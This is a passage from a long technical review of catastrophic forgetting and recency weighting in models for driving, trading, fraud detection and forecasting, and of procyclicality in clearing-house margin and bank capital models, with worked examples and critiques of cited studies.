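The paper reports an average reduction in forgetting of 5.26 metres, but its results show that this is the sum over four experiments, with five, six, seven and eight locations. The average is about 1.3 metres. The size of the memory is unclear. By the paper's calculation, the stores together held 2,000 samples, or 0.8% of the training data, but elsewhere it gives the size in batches of eight samples, which would make it about 6%.

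H2C beat joint training in three of the four experiments, but Lin and colleagues allowed joint training only one pass over the data to keep the comparison equal. A developer who retrains offline would normally make many passes, so these results don't show that a small store is better than full retraining.

As in the planner experiments, the last update mattered more than the number of updates. Without protection, the average increase in error on earlier locations was 1.78 metres with five locations and 1.51 with six. It fell to 0.66 with seven and rose to 1.65 with eight. The seventh location was an American intersection with more data than any other, and the eighth was a motorway merge in China. Presumably the intersection had more in common with the earlier locations, though the paper doesn't test this.

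One comparison suggests that storing a random selection of past samples protects rare situations poorly. DER, a rival method, selects its samples purely at random, so a location with half as much data gets half as many places in the store. The first intersection had about half as many samples as the roundabout that followed it. After the third location, DER's share of missed guesses had risen by 37.6 percentage points at the intersection but by only 12.8 at the roundabout. With H2C, both rose by about one point. Lin and colleagues think the uneven storage may be an important cause. If having half as many stored samples matters this much, a random store is unlikely to protect a situation that makes up one sample in 100,000. A store of 2,000 samples would most likely contain no examples of it.

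In *Escaping Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Online Continual Learning for Motion Forecasting*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested another replay method, SyReM, on 11 locations from the same dataset. SyReM adjusts each training step to limit any increase in the average loss on the stored samples. To help the network learn the newest data, it also replays the stored samples most similar to that data. The researchers report less forgetting and better predictions at new locations than with the methods they compared it to.

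Neither part of SyReM seems well suited to tail events. As with negative flips, the rare recordings would need a separate limit, because the model can get worse on one of them with little change in the average. And if the newest data comes from routine traffic, the samples most similar to it will usually be routine too.

Both motion-forecasting studies train their models in a single pass over a continuous stream. Lin, Lu and colleagues argue that this suits the real-time demands of driving better than long offline training. But a developer who retrains offline before a release can store far more data and make repeated passes over it, so these experiments may show more forgetting than would occur in practice.

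Their results are also open loop, and better predictions don't guarantee better driving. In one run by Li and colleagues, PlanTF with replay came 1.5 metres closer to the recorded paths than the deployed checkpoint did, but its driving score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

### From scenario groups to tail events

Most of the scene types that these planners and prediction networks forgot were everyday ones, such as waiting for pedestrians or entering roundabouts. Even the smallest training group in ContinualDrive has 11,282 samples, and the location with the fewest samples in the H2C experiments has 3,400.

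This makes it hard to say how far the results carry over to tail events, because two differences should affect forgetting in opposite ways. A reaction learned from three recordings probably has less support in a model's weights than one learned from thousands, and may be easier to lose. But each update in these experiments contains only one kind of scene or one location. Three months of fleet logs would mix all the common kinds, which should cause less interference than a long session on a single kind. The experiments by Li and colleagues support this, since joint training on mixed groups did much less damage than training on the same groups in sequence.

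None of the studies follows a commercial fleet. PlanTF's deployed checkpoint never ran in a car, and the logs in the small test panel come from only nine days in the summer and autumn of 2021. The experiments therefore can't show how often real releases forget a rare event, or whether developers catch the loss before release.

A developer could test forgetting directly by updating a deployed checkpoint on several months of ordinary fleet logs, with and without the old recordings of a breakdown on the hard shoulder, and comparing how the resulting versions handle that scene in simulation. Mao and colleagues included rare scenes but did not simulate them, and Li and colleagues used simulation and repeated updates but did not choose scenes for their rarity.

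## Experiments on forecasting and trading models

Anyone with past price data can train a trading model on different periods and test it on a known crisis. These backtests often compare a rolling window with an expanding window, which keeps all earlier data. If a model does badly in a new crisis because earlier crises have dropped out of its training data, the expanding window should have its biggest advantage in crises.

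No published backtest seems to isolate this effect. The closest ones also change the amount of data or the type of model when they remove the crises, and the short window performs better in some of their results.

### Training windows in recessions

*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares three models for forecasting the returns of 17 American industries, using data from September 1987 to November 2016: a linear model trained on the latest 64 months, a random forest trained on the same 64 months, and a random forest trained on all the data since 1987. A random forest averages many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns than a linear model. In the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008, the linear model trained on 64 months beat the random forest trained on the full history in more than half of the industries.

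In September 2008 a 64-month window went back only to May 2003, so the linear model had trained on no earlier recession, while the random forest had trained on two. But the models also differ in type. Until 1993 the data went back less than 64 months, so in the 1990 recession both models had trained on the same months, and only their type can explain the difference. Comparing the two random forests would better isolate the effect of the training window. The one with the short window did better in several years, but the years that Capponi and colleagues name (1994, 1996 and 2003) were all outside recessions.

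Capponi and colleagues' main proposal is a method that picks one model each month from many candidates trained on different windows. It compares the candidates' past errors and uses the data to set how far back each comparison goes. They tested it against rules that always look back over the same length of time. They scored forecasts by $R^2$, which is zero for a forecast no better than always predicting a return of zero.

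Judging models on a long record worked nearly as well as the adaptive rule in the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The adaptive rule scored 0.125 in 2001 and 0.041 in 2008, and the best long look-back scored 0.117 and 0.039. In 1990 the adaptive rule scored 0.027 and the shortest look-back 0.009, while the longer look-backs and a model that switches between market regimes scored below zero. However, the longest possible record in 1990 covered at most about three and a half years. The recessions of 1990 and 2001 lasted only about eight months each, which is very little data for ranking methods.

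*Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) gives some support to longer windows. For options on the S&P 500 share index, expanding windows gave steadier results, and neural networks were especially unstable with rolling windows. The paper suggests that abruptly removing old data made the networks worse. Forgetting could explain this instability, but so could the smaller amount of data in a rolling window.

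Two backtests tune trading rules rather than neural networks. *Relief-Gated Relative Rotation for QQQ-DIA Allocation* (2026) tests a rule that divides money between two American index funds. Its results with an expanding window were close to those with a rolling window of 756 trading days, or three years, and the expanding version traded less in later periods. *Continuous Cash-Overlay Filters for a Static Growth--Defensive Risk Sleeve* (2026) tests a rule that moves part of a portfolio into cash when markets look dangerous. Expanding windows gave more consistent results than rolling ones when the researchers varied the starting date.

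From January 2020, one expanding version of the cash rule limited the largest fall to 20.0%, compared with 23.8% without the rule. Annual growth was almost the same, at 15.79% with the rule and 15.84% without it. The period includes the shocks of March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, but the totals don't show how the rule performed in each one. No comparison of training windows seems to give separate results for the last two shocks.

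By itself, a poor result in a crisis is also weak evidence of forgetting, because a model refitted on all past data can do poorly too. *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations* (2026) predicts the gap between the cost of borrowing dollars directly and the cost of borrowing them through currency swaps. The researcher refitted the model every year on all past data, but it explained only 30% of the variation in 2020, compared with 50% over 2011–2025.

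### A test that would isolate the loss

Suppose a firm trains a model on data up to the end of 2009 and updates it every quarter until the end of 2019. To find out whether the updates removed a competence learned in 2008, it could compare four versions:

- the 2009 checkpoint without any updates
- the model updated only on new data
- the model updated on new data plus the recordings from autumn 2008
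- the model updated on new data plus an equal amount of calm data from before 2008

The version with old calm data is a necessary control because an expanding window adds both old crises and much other data, and either could explain its advantage over a rolling window.

The firm would score all four versions on autumn 2008 and on March 2020. For 2008 it should use shares that it left out of all training, since a model could otherwise do well by recalling prices. If the 2009 checkpoint handles those shares well and the version updated only on new data doesn't, the updates caused forgetting. If that version also loses money in March 2020, while the one that kept the 2008 data does well, the forgetting was costly. If both lose money in March 2020, what the model learned from 2008 probably didn't carry over to the new crisis. The firm should also repeat the updates with several random seeds,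 for the same reason as in the driving experiments.

*Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares models trained on an expanding window and on a 252-day window, scores them on the same dates, and refits each model only once before each of five test periods. For Apple shares, the first test period runs from June 2002 to July 2006. If the periods are equally long, the second would end around September 2010, and the short-window model would enter the 2008 crisis trained only on the year ending in July 2006. Scoring autumn 2008 separately would show how much the window mattered, though the test would still need the control with old calm data.

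### Sequential training on waves and electricity data

Researchers have measured forgetting directly in forecasting models, but mostly outside markets. In *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) trained SAMformer, a small forecasting network, on four synthetic datasets in turn. Each dataset was made by adding together three, four or ten sine waves. They did the same with three larger models that other developers had already trained on many kinds of time series.

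| Model | Parameters | Error on the first dataset, just after training on it | After three more datasets | After three more, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMformer | 100,000 | 0.45 | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| Chronos-small | 28 million | 0.13 | 1.57 | 0.23 |
| Chronos-base | 120 million | 0.12 | 2.55 | 0.25 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 500 million | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Three quarters of the increase in SAMformer's error came from training on the next dataset, which raised the error to 1.65. The largest model forgot the least, but Chronos-base forgot more than the smaller Chronos model. Replay reduced forgetting in all four models, but it raised SAMformer's error on the newest dataset from 1.20 to 2.09.

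Training a model on one dataset can make it less accurate on another than if it had not been trained at all. When Karaouli and colleagues trained SAMformer only on the third dataset, its error on the second was 52% higher than that of an untrained copy. They propose using this comparison to predict forgetting, because a standard measure of the similarity between two series had failed to do so. A trading firm could run the same check by training a new copy of its model on a month of routine prices, then comparing its error on an archived crash with that of an untrained copy.

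Forgetting was milder with real data. SAMformer's error on French household electricity use rose from 1.66 to 2.69 after it trained on solar output, the consumption of a single household, and wind output. But the French household-use, solar and wind data all cover 2021 to 2025, so the model moved to new subjects rather than to a later period. A trading model usually keeps forecasting the same subject as time passes. In both experiments, the model also forgot a whole dataset rather than a few bad weeks within one.

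### Zero forgetting on four stocks

*HQNN-CL* (Saeed, Jamil and Ullah, 2026) uses market data and reports a backward transfer of exactly 0.0000 on all four stocks tested. Its forecasting network includes a simulated quantum circuit. To protect against forgetting, it uses a replay buffer and elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier data.

The data run from July 2016 to mid-2026. Saeed and colleagues used the first 70% for training and divided it into three consecutive periods of about 2.3 years each. March 2020 falls in the middle period, so only one update follows it. The 2008 crisis predates the data, and August 2024 and April 2025 came after the last update. March 2020 makes up only about 4% of the trading days in its period, so the average error could hide a large loss of accuracy in that month.

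The replay buffer also makes the test easier. It holds up to 1,500 examples, while the first two periods together contain only about 1,150 trading days. The buffer can therefore keep every earlier example while the network trains on the last period, so the experiment can't show what happens once crash data are gone.

The network may also have had little forecasting skill to lose. It predicts the next day's return and applies it to the latest closing price, so even a forecast of no change would give a price close to the right one. For Microsoft, its typical error was 6.83 dollars, and six of the seven rival models had errors within 0.03 dollars of that. On days that the method classifies as highly volatile, an ordinary recurrent network without continual learning had a slightly lower error for Microsoft than HQNN-CL, at 10.371 dollars against 10.381.

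None of this explains a value of exactly zero. Updating a network nearly always changes its errors, and a match to four decimal places on four stocks is implausible. The paper gives no formula for backward transfer. A calculation that set small values to zero, or that compared the final model with itself, would produce this result, but so might other mistakes.

### A simulated market that changes and changes back

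In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) found clear losses from updating in a simulated share market. The agent is a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. It first learned to trade without other learning market makers, then went through eight stages of 50 trading sessions each, with 0, 5, 1, 7, 1, 7, 5 and 0 such competitors.

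| Method | Average reward over five runs |
|---|---|
| Original agent, never updated | 3,240 |
| Continual update | 1,923 |
| Continual update with half the learning rate | 3,432 |
| Continual update with half old and half new examples | 2,884 |
| Continual update with elastic weight consolidation, best setting | 3,823 |
| Choosing among four saved agents | 4,747 |

Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, turned a large loss into a small average gain, but the results varied so much between runs that the gain may be due to chance. Replay did worse than never updating the agent. Elastic weight consolidation helped, but the average fell to 3,120 when the penalty was ten times as strong.

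The best method switched between four agents, each trained against a different number of competitors. Even random switching, with each agent trading for a stretch, earned 4,170. This supports the earlier point that choosing among saved models is easier than relearning. However, Fernández Vicente trained one agent for every situation that would occur, and a firm can't train an agent for a kind of crash it has never seen.

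The return to zero competitors at the end would allow a direct test of forgetting, but the table gives averages over the whole run, which combine the loss of old skills with the difficulty of learning new ones. An agent trained from the start against seven competitors earned only 1,531, so part of the damage may come from poor learning in those sessions. The sequence also contains no crash.

### How much newer data help

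Updating a model helps when the behaviour it predicts keeps changing. *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection* (Lebichot, Siblini et al., 2024) tested 13 methods on 50 million online card payments from 153 days. The main measure was the share of real fraud among the 100 most suspicious cases each day. A model that was never updated reached 20.5%, one retrained every day on a recent 61-day window reached 22.6%, and one updated with each new day's data reached 23.0%.

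The daily updates made the model less accurate on earlier days. But Lebichot and colleagues measured this loss against the model's accuracy on each day's payments just after it had trained on them. Part of the loss may therefore come from forgetting individual payments, as language models forgot the benchmark questions, rather than from forgetting a type of fraud.

They describe catastrophic forgetting as the loss of patterns that have been absent for a long time, and mention holidays and data leaks as rare events that matter for fraud. Their experiment doesn't show such a loss, because 153 days is too short for a yearly pattern to disappear and return. They leave recurring patterns such as Christmas shopping to later work.

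The most accurate method reached 26.2% but did poorly on earlier days. Lebichot and colleagues preferred a group of ten networks in which only the last layer could change, which reached 25.4% and forgot less. Elastic weight consolidation is meant to prevent forgetting, but it forgot the most because the researchers had chosen its settings for accuracy on new payments. A trading firm could weaken such a method in the same way by tuning it on recent profits.

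Google's photograph experiment is weaker evidence for favoring recent data than it first seems. The continually trained classifier's performance started lower but declined more slowly, and Jain and Shenoy give no figures showing whether it ever overtook the classifier trained on all the data. Their own method weights each photograph and normally uses all the data. When there is too much data for that, they apply the weights within each batch of new data, which beat ordinary continual training.

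Later work on markets hasn't settled whether models should drop old data. Capponi and colleagues found that a simple model with a short window can do well in recessions, but results were steadier with expanding windows in the option-price and cash-rule backtests. None of these studies shows that dropping data from old crashes is harmless.

### Few crashes to test on

Even the four-version test would give weak evidence, because there are so few crises to run it on. Suppose a firm repeats it for 2008, March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, each time with an earlier crisis to keep or remove. If removing old crises makes no difference, the model without them would still do worse in all four by chance with probability

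$$0.5^4=\frac{1}{16}\approx 6\%.$$

Even a perfect record would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The crises also had different causes, including bank failures, a pandemic and tariffs, so a model might fail in one simply because it had never seen that kind of crisis.

Testing more shares barely helps, because they fall together. If the results for $n$ shares all have correlation $\rho$ with each other, their average is only as reliable as that of

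$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent shares. With a correlation of 0.8, the 17 industries in the study by Capponi and colleagues would count as 1.23 independent ones, and 500 shares as 1.25. More random seeds show how much the training varies, but they add no crashes.

When researchers choose a window, they also already know how each crisis turned out. If ten equally good windows differ in their crash results only by independent chance, the best will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. Real windows overlap, which reduces the effect, but one crash is too little data to tell a good window from a lucky one.

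The choice of test period can matter just as much. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tested a cautious trading agent built on a language model. In 2021–2023 the agent lost 15.9%, while buying and holding the same assets lost 34.2%. Over four two-year periods, though, the agent gained an average of 9.0%, compared with 22.1% for buying and holding. The periods overlap by a year, so they aren't four independent tests.

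Finally, a backtest on recorded prices is open loop, meaning the model's orders don't change the prices. A model that sells at the right moment in a funding squeeze may therefore look excellent even if nobody would have bought at the recorded price. In Fernández Vicente's simulation, orders affect prices and other traders respond. A firm could simulate as many crashes as it wanted this way, but it would have to decide how the other traders behave in a panic, and the results would depend on that decision.

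## Margin and risk models calibrated on recent prices

For decades, banks and clearing houses have based the risk estimates they use every day on recent prices. Regulators have published what happened when markets turned, and this is the longest public record of recency weighting in finance. Most of the models are statistical models with few parameters, so researchers can study the effects of recency weighting without the interference that occurs in neural networks.

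For many derivatives, a clearing house, or central counterparty, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If a trader defaults, the clearing house must close out the trader's positions and may lose money doing so. It holds collateral, called initial margin, to cover that loss. (Variation margin is separate and settles gains and losses as prices move.) Clearing houses often set initial margin using value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability. If the one-day 99% VaR is $5, the portfolio should lose more than $5 on about one day in a hundred.

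Margin is procyclical if it rises in stressed markets and falls in calm ones. Some rise is appropriate because the risk is higher. But a trader may have only two hours to meet a margin call, when others need cash too. Traders without enough cash must default or sell assets, which can push prices down further.

### How an old crisis leaves the window

Historical simulation, the simplest VaR model, sets margin at one of the largest losses in a window of past returns. With a 500-day window and a 99% level, the margin is the fifth-largest loss.

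Suppose the five largest losses on a $100 position over two calm years are $2.10, $2.20, $2.30, $2.40 and $2.50, so the margin is $2.10. A crisis then brings five daily losses, the smallest of them $5. After the first four, the margin has risen only to $2.50. After the fifth, it jumps to $5 and stays there for almost two years. Then the first crisis day leaves the window and only four remain. If the largest loss since the crisis is $2.50, the margin halves overnight, although nothing has happened in the market. It no longer covers a $4 loss that it would have covered the day before, which makes this a pass-to-fail case in the sense used for driving models.

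In a Bank of England study, *An investigation into the procyclicality of risk-based initial margin models* (Murphy, Vasios and Vause, 2014), 500-day models of American shares still included the losses of 2008 throughout 2009 and 2010. Those losses began to drop out in 2011, just as a new period of stress started. A model with a 200-day window raised the margin on a position originally worth $100 from $2.00 to $3.90 in five trading days that summer.

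Even a crisis in the window may have little effect. Filtered historical simulation, a popular refinement, divides each past return by the estimated volatility on that day and multiplies it by today's. A 10% fall on a day with an estimated volatility of 5% becomes a 2% fall once volatility is down to 1%. International guidance from 2013 on derivatives that don't go through a clearing house required firms to include a period of stress in their data. But as Murphy and colleagues point out, it didn't specify whether firms may scale down the returns from that period. A learned trading model could have the same weakness if its developer rescales all past returns to current volatility before training, because the old crash would then look like an ordinary bad day in the training data.

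Another lesson that carries over is to judge a model together with its update schedule. Margin set by SPAN, a widely used system, can be procyclical even though SPAN charges a fixed percentage of an asset's value, because clearing houses regularly reset that percentage, often using a VaR model.

However, a margin model recovers much more easily than a neural network. Putting the crisis data back restores the margin model's old estimate at once, whereas a neural network would need retraining, which might not bring back the old reaction.

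### Five margin models compared

The 2014 study compared five models on the S&P 500 share index from 2009 to 2012, and then again with 2008 included. It also used simulated returns, with 1,000 four-year runs for each of three statistical processes. The peak-to-trough ratio is the highest margin on an unchanged portfolio divided by the lowest. A second measure is the largest increase in that margin within a set number of days. The backtest checks whether losses exceeded the margin about as often as they should have, and a model fails if it scores above 6.6.

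| Model | Peak-to-trough ratio, 2009–2012 | The same, 2008–2012 | Largest 30-day increase, 2008–2012 (share of asset value) | Backtest score, 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.0% | 16.0 |
| Exponential weighting, decay factor 0.99 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.3% | 3.0 |
| The same, with a floor from long-run volatility | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 0.0 |
| Historical simulation, 500 days | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2% | 7.2 |
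| Historical simulation, rescaled to recent volatility | 6.2 | 7.7 | 6.7% | 3.3 |

The rescaled model passed the backtest easily, but its margin was nearly eight times as high at the peak as at the trough. The floor reduced this ratio but not the largest 30-day increase. The floor also gave the best backtest score, although losses that exceeded the floored margin did so by more than with any other model.

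Changing only the decay factor had a large effect. With exponential weighting, the margin on the position that started at $100 peaked at $6.40 with a decay factor of 0.90, $4.50 with 0.96 and $2.80 with 0.99. Clearing houses tend to use higher values than the 0.94 in RiskMetrics, but a high value delays the response to real changes. If annual volatility jumps from 20% to 40%, the estimate after 20 days is about 36% with a decay factor of 0.93 but only about 25% with 0.99. Murphy and colleagues conclude that no single value makes the estimate respond quickly to a lasting change without also responding to noise.

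### Margin calls in March 2020

When Covid-19 hit markets, the initial margin that clearing houses required for exchange-traded derivatives rose by 62% between the end of February and mid-March 2020. *Procyclicality in Central Counterparty Margin Models* (Odabasioglu, 2023), a Bank of Canada paper, takes this figure from a report by the international standard-setters for banks, market infrastructure and securities markets. Exchange-traded derivatives made up 46% of all required initial margin and about two-thirds of the increase, which implies the total rose by roughly 40%. *A CBA of APC* (Murphy and Vause, 2021), a Bank of England staff working paper, shows that the requirement more than doubled for some futures.

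Odabasioglu attributes the increase in margin, particularly for share derivatives, mainly to how the models reacted to volatility. Larger positions and price changes can also raise margin.

The margin protected the clearing houses but strained the traders who had to find the cash. No clearing house in the EU had to start default procedures in March or April 2020, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Review of the RTS with respect to the procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023).

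### The three European remedies

Suppose the margin on a $100 position is set at four times its estimated daily volatility. At a volatility of 1%, the margin is $4. If the estimate doubles, the margin rises to $8, and the trader must post another $4. The EU's 2013 technical standards require every clearing house to use at least one of three measures to limit such increases.

The first remedy is a margin buffer of at least 25%, which the clearing house may let traders use up temporarily when requirements rise significantly. In calm markets, the trader posts $5 instead of $4. When volatility rises, the clearing house stops adding the buffer, so the trader pays nothing more until the model's requirement passes $5. If the requirement reaches $8, the trader has to add $3. If the clearing house never released the buffer, the margin would rise from $5 to $10, and that $5 call would be larger than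 the $4 call with no buffer.

The second remedy gives at least 25% of the weight to stressed observations. One method is to calculate a separate margin from a crisis and blend the two. If daily volatility was 3% in the crisis, the stressed margin is $12. The calm margin is then

$$0.75\times 4+0.25\times 12=6$$

dollars, and it rises to $9 when volatility doubles, so the call is again $3. But if a worse crisis brings volatility to 4%, the plain model requires $16 and the blend only $15. The remedy then lowers the margin when the risk is highest.

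Murphy, Vasios and Vause (2016), in *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin*, describe another method, which pools 250 stressed days with 750 recent ones and calculates a single VaR. They note that neither method always gives the higher margin. The two can also react very differently to new data. If returns are normally distributed, with daily volatility of 1% on the recent days and 3% on the stressed days, the one-day 99% VaR is 3.5% of the position for the blend and 5.3% for the pooled data. If volatility doubles across all the recent days, the blend rises to 5.2% but the pooled figure rises only to 5.6%, because most of the largest losses in the pool still come from the stressed days.

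The third remedy is a floor. Margin may not fall below the level implied by volatility over the past ten years. If one of those years had a daily volatility of 3% and the other nine had 1%, the ten-year figure is

$$\sqrt{0.9\times 1^2+0.1\times 3^2}\approx 1.34\%,$$

which puts the floor at $5.37 and reduces the call to $2.63. Once the crisis year is more than ten years old, the floor falls to $4 and no longer reduces the call.

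In March 2020, the Canadian Derivatives Clearing Corporation had a margin floor for its share-index futures based on the previous ten years, a period too short to include the financial crisis of 2008–09. Odabasioglu calculates that the floor reduced the largest 30-day increase in margin by only about 10% and did not reduce the largest two-day increase.

### Costs and benefits of each remedy

The 2016 study tested remedies on a portfolio of interest-rate, currency and credit derivatives like one that two large dealers might hold with each other. It simulated 1,000 12-year paths, using the first ten years of each to calibrate the remedies and the last two to test them. Because Murphy and colleagues specified the process that generated the returns, they could calculate the correct margin and measure any excess or shortfall. However, they fitted this process to data from January 2009 to June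 2014, which excludes the autumn of 2008.

The buffer's performance depended on when the clearing house released it. Murphy and colleagues let traders use the buffer once margin including the buffer would exceed a set ceiling. With the ceiling at the 70th percentile of past margins, the average large 30-day increase fell by 24 percentage points. With the ceiling above any past margin, the buffer gave no benefit and made margin more expensive. A floor at the 10th percentile reduced the average large increase by almost 10 points.

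Murphy and Vause then compared costs, using the yen–dollar exchange rate from 1984 to 2020. Under their baseline model, filtered historical simulation with a decay factor of 0.98, margin averaged 2.6% of the position's face value. It was more than three times that average on only 43 of 8,874 days. Protection against large margin calls is therefore expensive, because traders pay for it on thousands of days when they don't need it.

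- The floor added about 0.3% of face value to the average margin. It narrowed the gap between peak and trough but reduced large calls only modestly, because these often started from margins already above the floor.
- The buffer raised the average margin by almost 25% and reduced both kinds of procyclicality by relatively little.
- The 25% stress weight also made margin considerably more expensive, but it noticeably reduced both kinds.
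- Raising the decay factor to 0.995 cost little and reduced large calls by more than any of these three.

The buffer performed poorly partly because Murphy and Vause released it late, only in the most stressed 1% of conditions. The 2016 study found the best balance with ceilings between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

They repeated the comparison on a mix of three currencies and on the price gap between two kinds of oil. The buffer made large margin calls bigger for the currency mix. The floor didn't reduce large calls in either portfolio. The stress weight and the higher decay factor still helped without any adjustment.

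The cost of a higher decay factor seems implausibly low, and the backtest may be one reason. A model that should fail on 0.5% of days, or about four days in three years, can fail on up to nine and still pass. A model that responds too slowly in a single crisis could easily pass. Murphy and Vause note that designers of more sophisticated models would typically add other tests.

They also tested a cap that limited the margin to the 95th percentile of past levels. For the yen–dollar position, it reduced both procyclicality and cost and still just passed the backtest. Many failures happen on the first day of a crisis, before the model has raised the margin, so limiting the later increase does little harm to the backtest result. But losses beyond the capped margin fall on a default fund that all the clearing house's members pay into.

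### Why the stress weight matters more than the stress period

Odabasioglu found that the weight on the stress period matters more for reducing procyclicality than how severe that period is, and that the remedy works well only if the weight is high enough. The arithmetic of the blend helps explain this. Write $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the plain model's margin before and after a shock, $s$ for the stressed margin and $w$ for its weight. The call is

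$$\bigl[(1-w)m_1+ws\bigr]-\bigl[(1-w)m_0+ws\bigr]=(1-w)(m_1-m_0).$$

The stressed margin cancels out as long as it stays fixed during the shock. In the earlier example, where volatility doubles, this gives:

| Stress weight | Stressed margin | Calm margin | Margin after the shock | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $4 | $8 | $4 |
| 25% | $12 | $6 | $9 | $3 |
| 25% | $16 | $7 | $10 | $3 |
| 50% | $12 | $8 | $10 | $2 |

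A harsher stress period costs the trader another dollar in calm markets without reducing the margin call. It lowers the ratio of peak to trough margin and makes the margin safer if the next crisis is severe. Odabasioglu measures procyclicality by the largest increase in margin rather than by this ratio, which favours giving the stress period more weight over choosing a harsher one. The legal minimum weight of 25% reduces the call by only a quarter, which may not be enough when margin requirements double.

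### The rules now in force

The original 2013 options still appear to be in force in the EU. In July 2023, ESMA sent the European Commission a revision that kept the three options but would have made clearing houses justify their choice, measure procyclicality and document when they may release a buffer. It would also have required them to consider a buffer above 25%, because some margin increases in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, were too large for the buffer to absorb.

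The Commission had three months to decide, but there is no sign that it adopted the revision. The law firm CMS's page on the *Review of the RTS with respect to the pro-cyclicality of CCP margin* (2023), updated in March 2026, lists no later step. ESMA has since consulted on other changes to the same regulation, but these concern collateral guarantees and investment policy, according to A&O Shearman (2026).

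A separate law, in force since December 2024, requires clearing houses to explain to their members how their margin models behave in stressed markets. ESMA's *Final Report on the Draft RTS on Margin Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the detailed standards, which are still in draft. ESMA had proposed that clearing houses also disclose how margins respond to changes in the model's parameters, which would have helped traders predict their next margin call. It dropped the proposal after clearing houses questioned its usefulness and objected to the extra work.

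### Stressed value-at-risk in bank capital

Banks use similar models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Before 2008, these models relied on recent data, so banks entered the crisis after several calm years with relatively low capital requirements. In 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, added a second calculation called stressed VaR. The bank calculates the VaR of its current portfolio as if markets were behaving as they did in a continuous 12-month period of severe stress relevant to that portfolio.

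The capital requirement is the sum of the two figures, each multiplied by at least 3. Suppose a bank's ordinary VaR is $10 million, its stressed VaR is $30 million, and both have been steady. With multipliers of 3, it needs $120 million of capital. If market volatility then doubles the ordinary VaR for long enough to affect the average that the rules use, the requirement rises by 25%, to $150 million. A requirement based only on ordinary VaR would have doubled.

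The successor standard replaces both figures with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The bank must calculate it from the 12 months that would have been worst for its current portfolio, chosen from a history that goes back at least to 2007, and weight all the days in that period equally. That history always includes 2008, so the standard avoids the problem with the Canadian floor.

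Many of the prices that affect a modern portfolio have no data from 2007, however. A bank may therefore calculate the stressed loss from a smaller set of risk factors and scale it up:

$$ES=ES_{\text{reduced, stress}}\times\frac{ES_{\text{full, current}}}{ES_{\text{reduced, current}}}.$$

The ratio must be at least 1. It depends on current data, so recent prices still affect the result. Using it also assumes that the missing factors would add the same proportion to losses in a crisis as they do now.

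The EU has repeatedly postponed this part of the standard, most recently to 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). Until then, EU banks with approved internal models continue to use stressed VaR.

### Costly margins and the wrong crisis

Critics object that calibrating on fixed stress data ties up money in calm years to prepare for a crisis that may never recur. In the example above, a 25% stress weight raised margin in calm periods by half. Murphy and Vause do not settle whether smaller margin calls are worth such costs. The chosen stress period may also be too mild. In the 2016 simulations, one drawn from the 30th percentile of past volatility led to margins that were too low.

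One answer, proposed in the 2016 study, is to lower the weight as volatility rises, from 50% in a completely calm market to 25% when volatility reaches the level of the stress period, and further beyond that. In the simulations, this reduced both procyclicality and shortfalls. But the gain can be small in the worst case. In the earlier example with a volatility of 4%, varying the weight reduces the shortfall against the plain model from $1 to about 79 cents and raises the calm margin from $6 to about $7.20. A clearing house could instead charge the higher of the blended margin and the plain model's margin, which would remove the shortfall but allow larger calls.

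Murphy and colleagues also suggest that regulators could limit how much margin rises and let each clearing house find the cheapest way to comply. For example, a regulator could cap the margin call over a 30-day period at half the starting margin. Some limit of this kind seems necessary because clearing houses that compete for business have a reason to prefer models that set low margins in calm markets.

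Stress data don't have to predict the next crisis to be useful in setting margin. A fixed stress component reduces the margin call by the same amount whether a banking crisis or a pandemic causes it. Margin only has to be large enough, and more of it protects the clearing house in any crisis. A firm could use fixed stress data in the same way to limit the size of a learned model's positions. But the model also has to choose whether to buy or sell, and training it on a different kind of crisis can lead it to choose wrongly.

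## What deployed fleets and funds have shown

Regulators have studied margin models in detail. For driverless fleets and quantitative funds, outsiders have to rely mostly on recall filings, letters to investors and press statements. Nobody writes these documents to establish whether a model forgot something, so each case needs the same three questions:

- Did the system once handle the situation?
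- Did an update remove that ability?
- Is there evidence that missing or outweighed data caused the loss?

A case counts as forgetting only if the answer to all three questions is yes. An update can remove an ability for reasons unrelated to data, such as a programming error or a badly chosen priority. Engineers use the term "regression" for any fault that a new version introduces, and replaying old data would fix only some of these.

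### Renaissance Technologies in 2020

Renaissance Technologies is the largest quantitative hedge fund firm. Its Institutional Equities fund lost 19% in 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*, which draws on letters to investors. Its two other funds for outside investors lost 31% and 32%, while Medallion, a fund closed to outsiders, gained 76%.

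Renaissance told clients that its funds for outside investors had too little protection against a falling market in March and too much in the rebound from April to June, because its models had "overcompensated" for the original trouble. In an earlier letter, it said that its trading systems had added market exposure in early January and reduced it later in the quarter. The systems based these changes on estimates of beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market.

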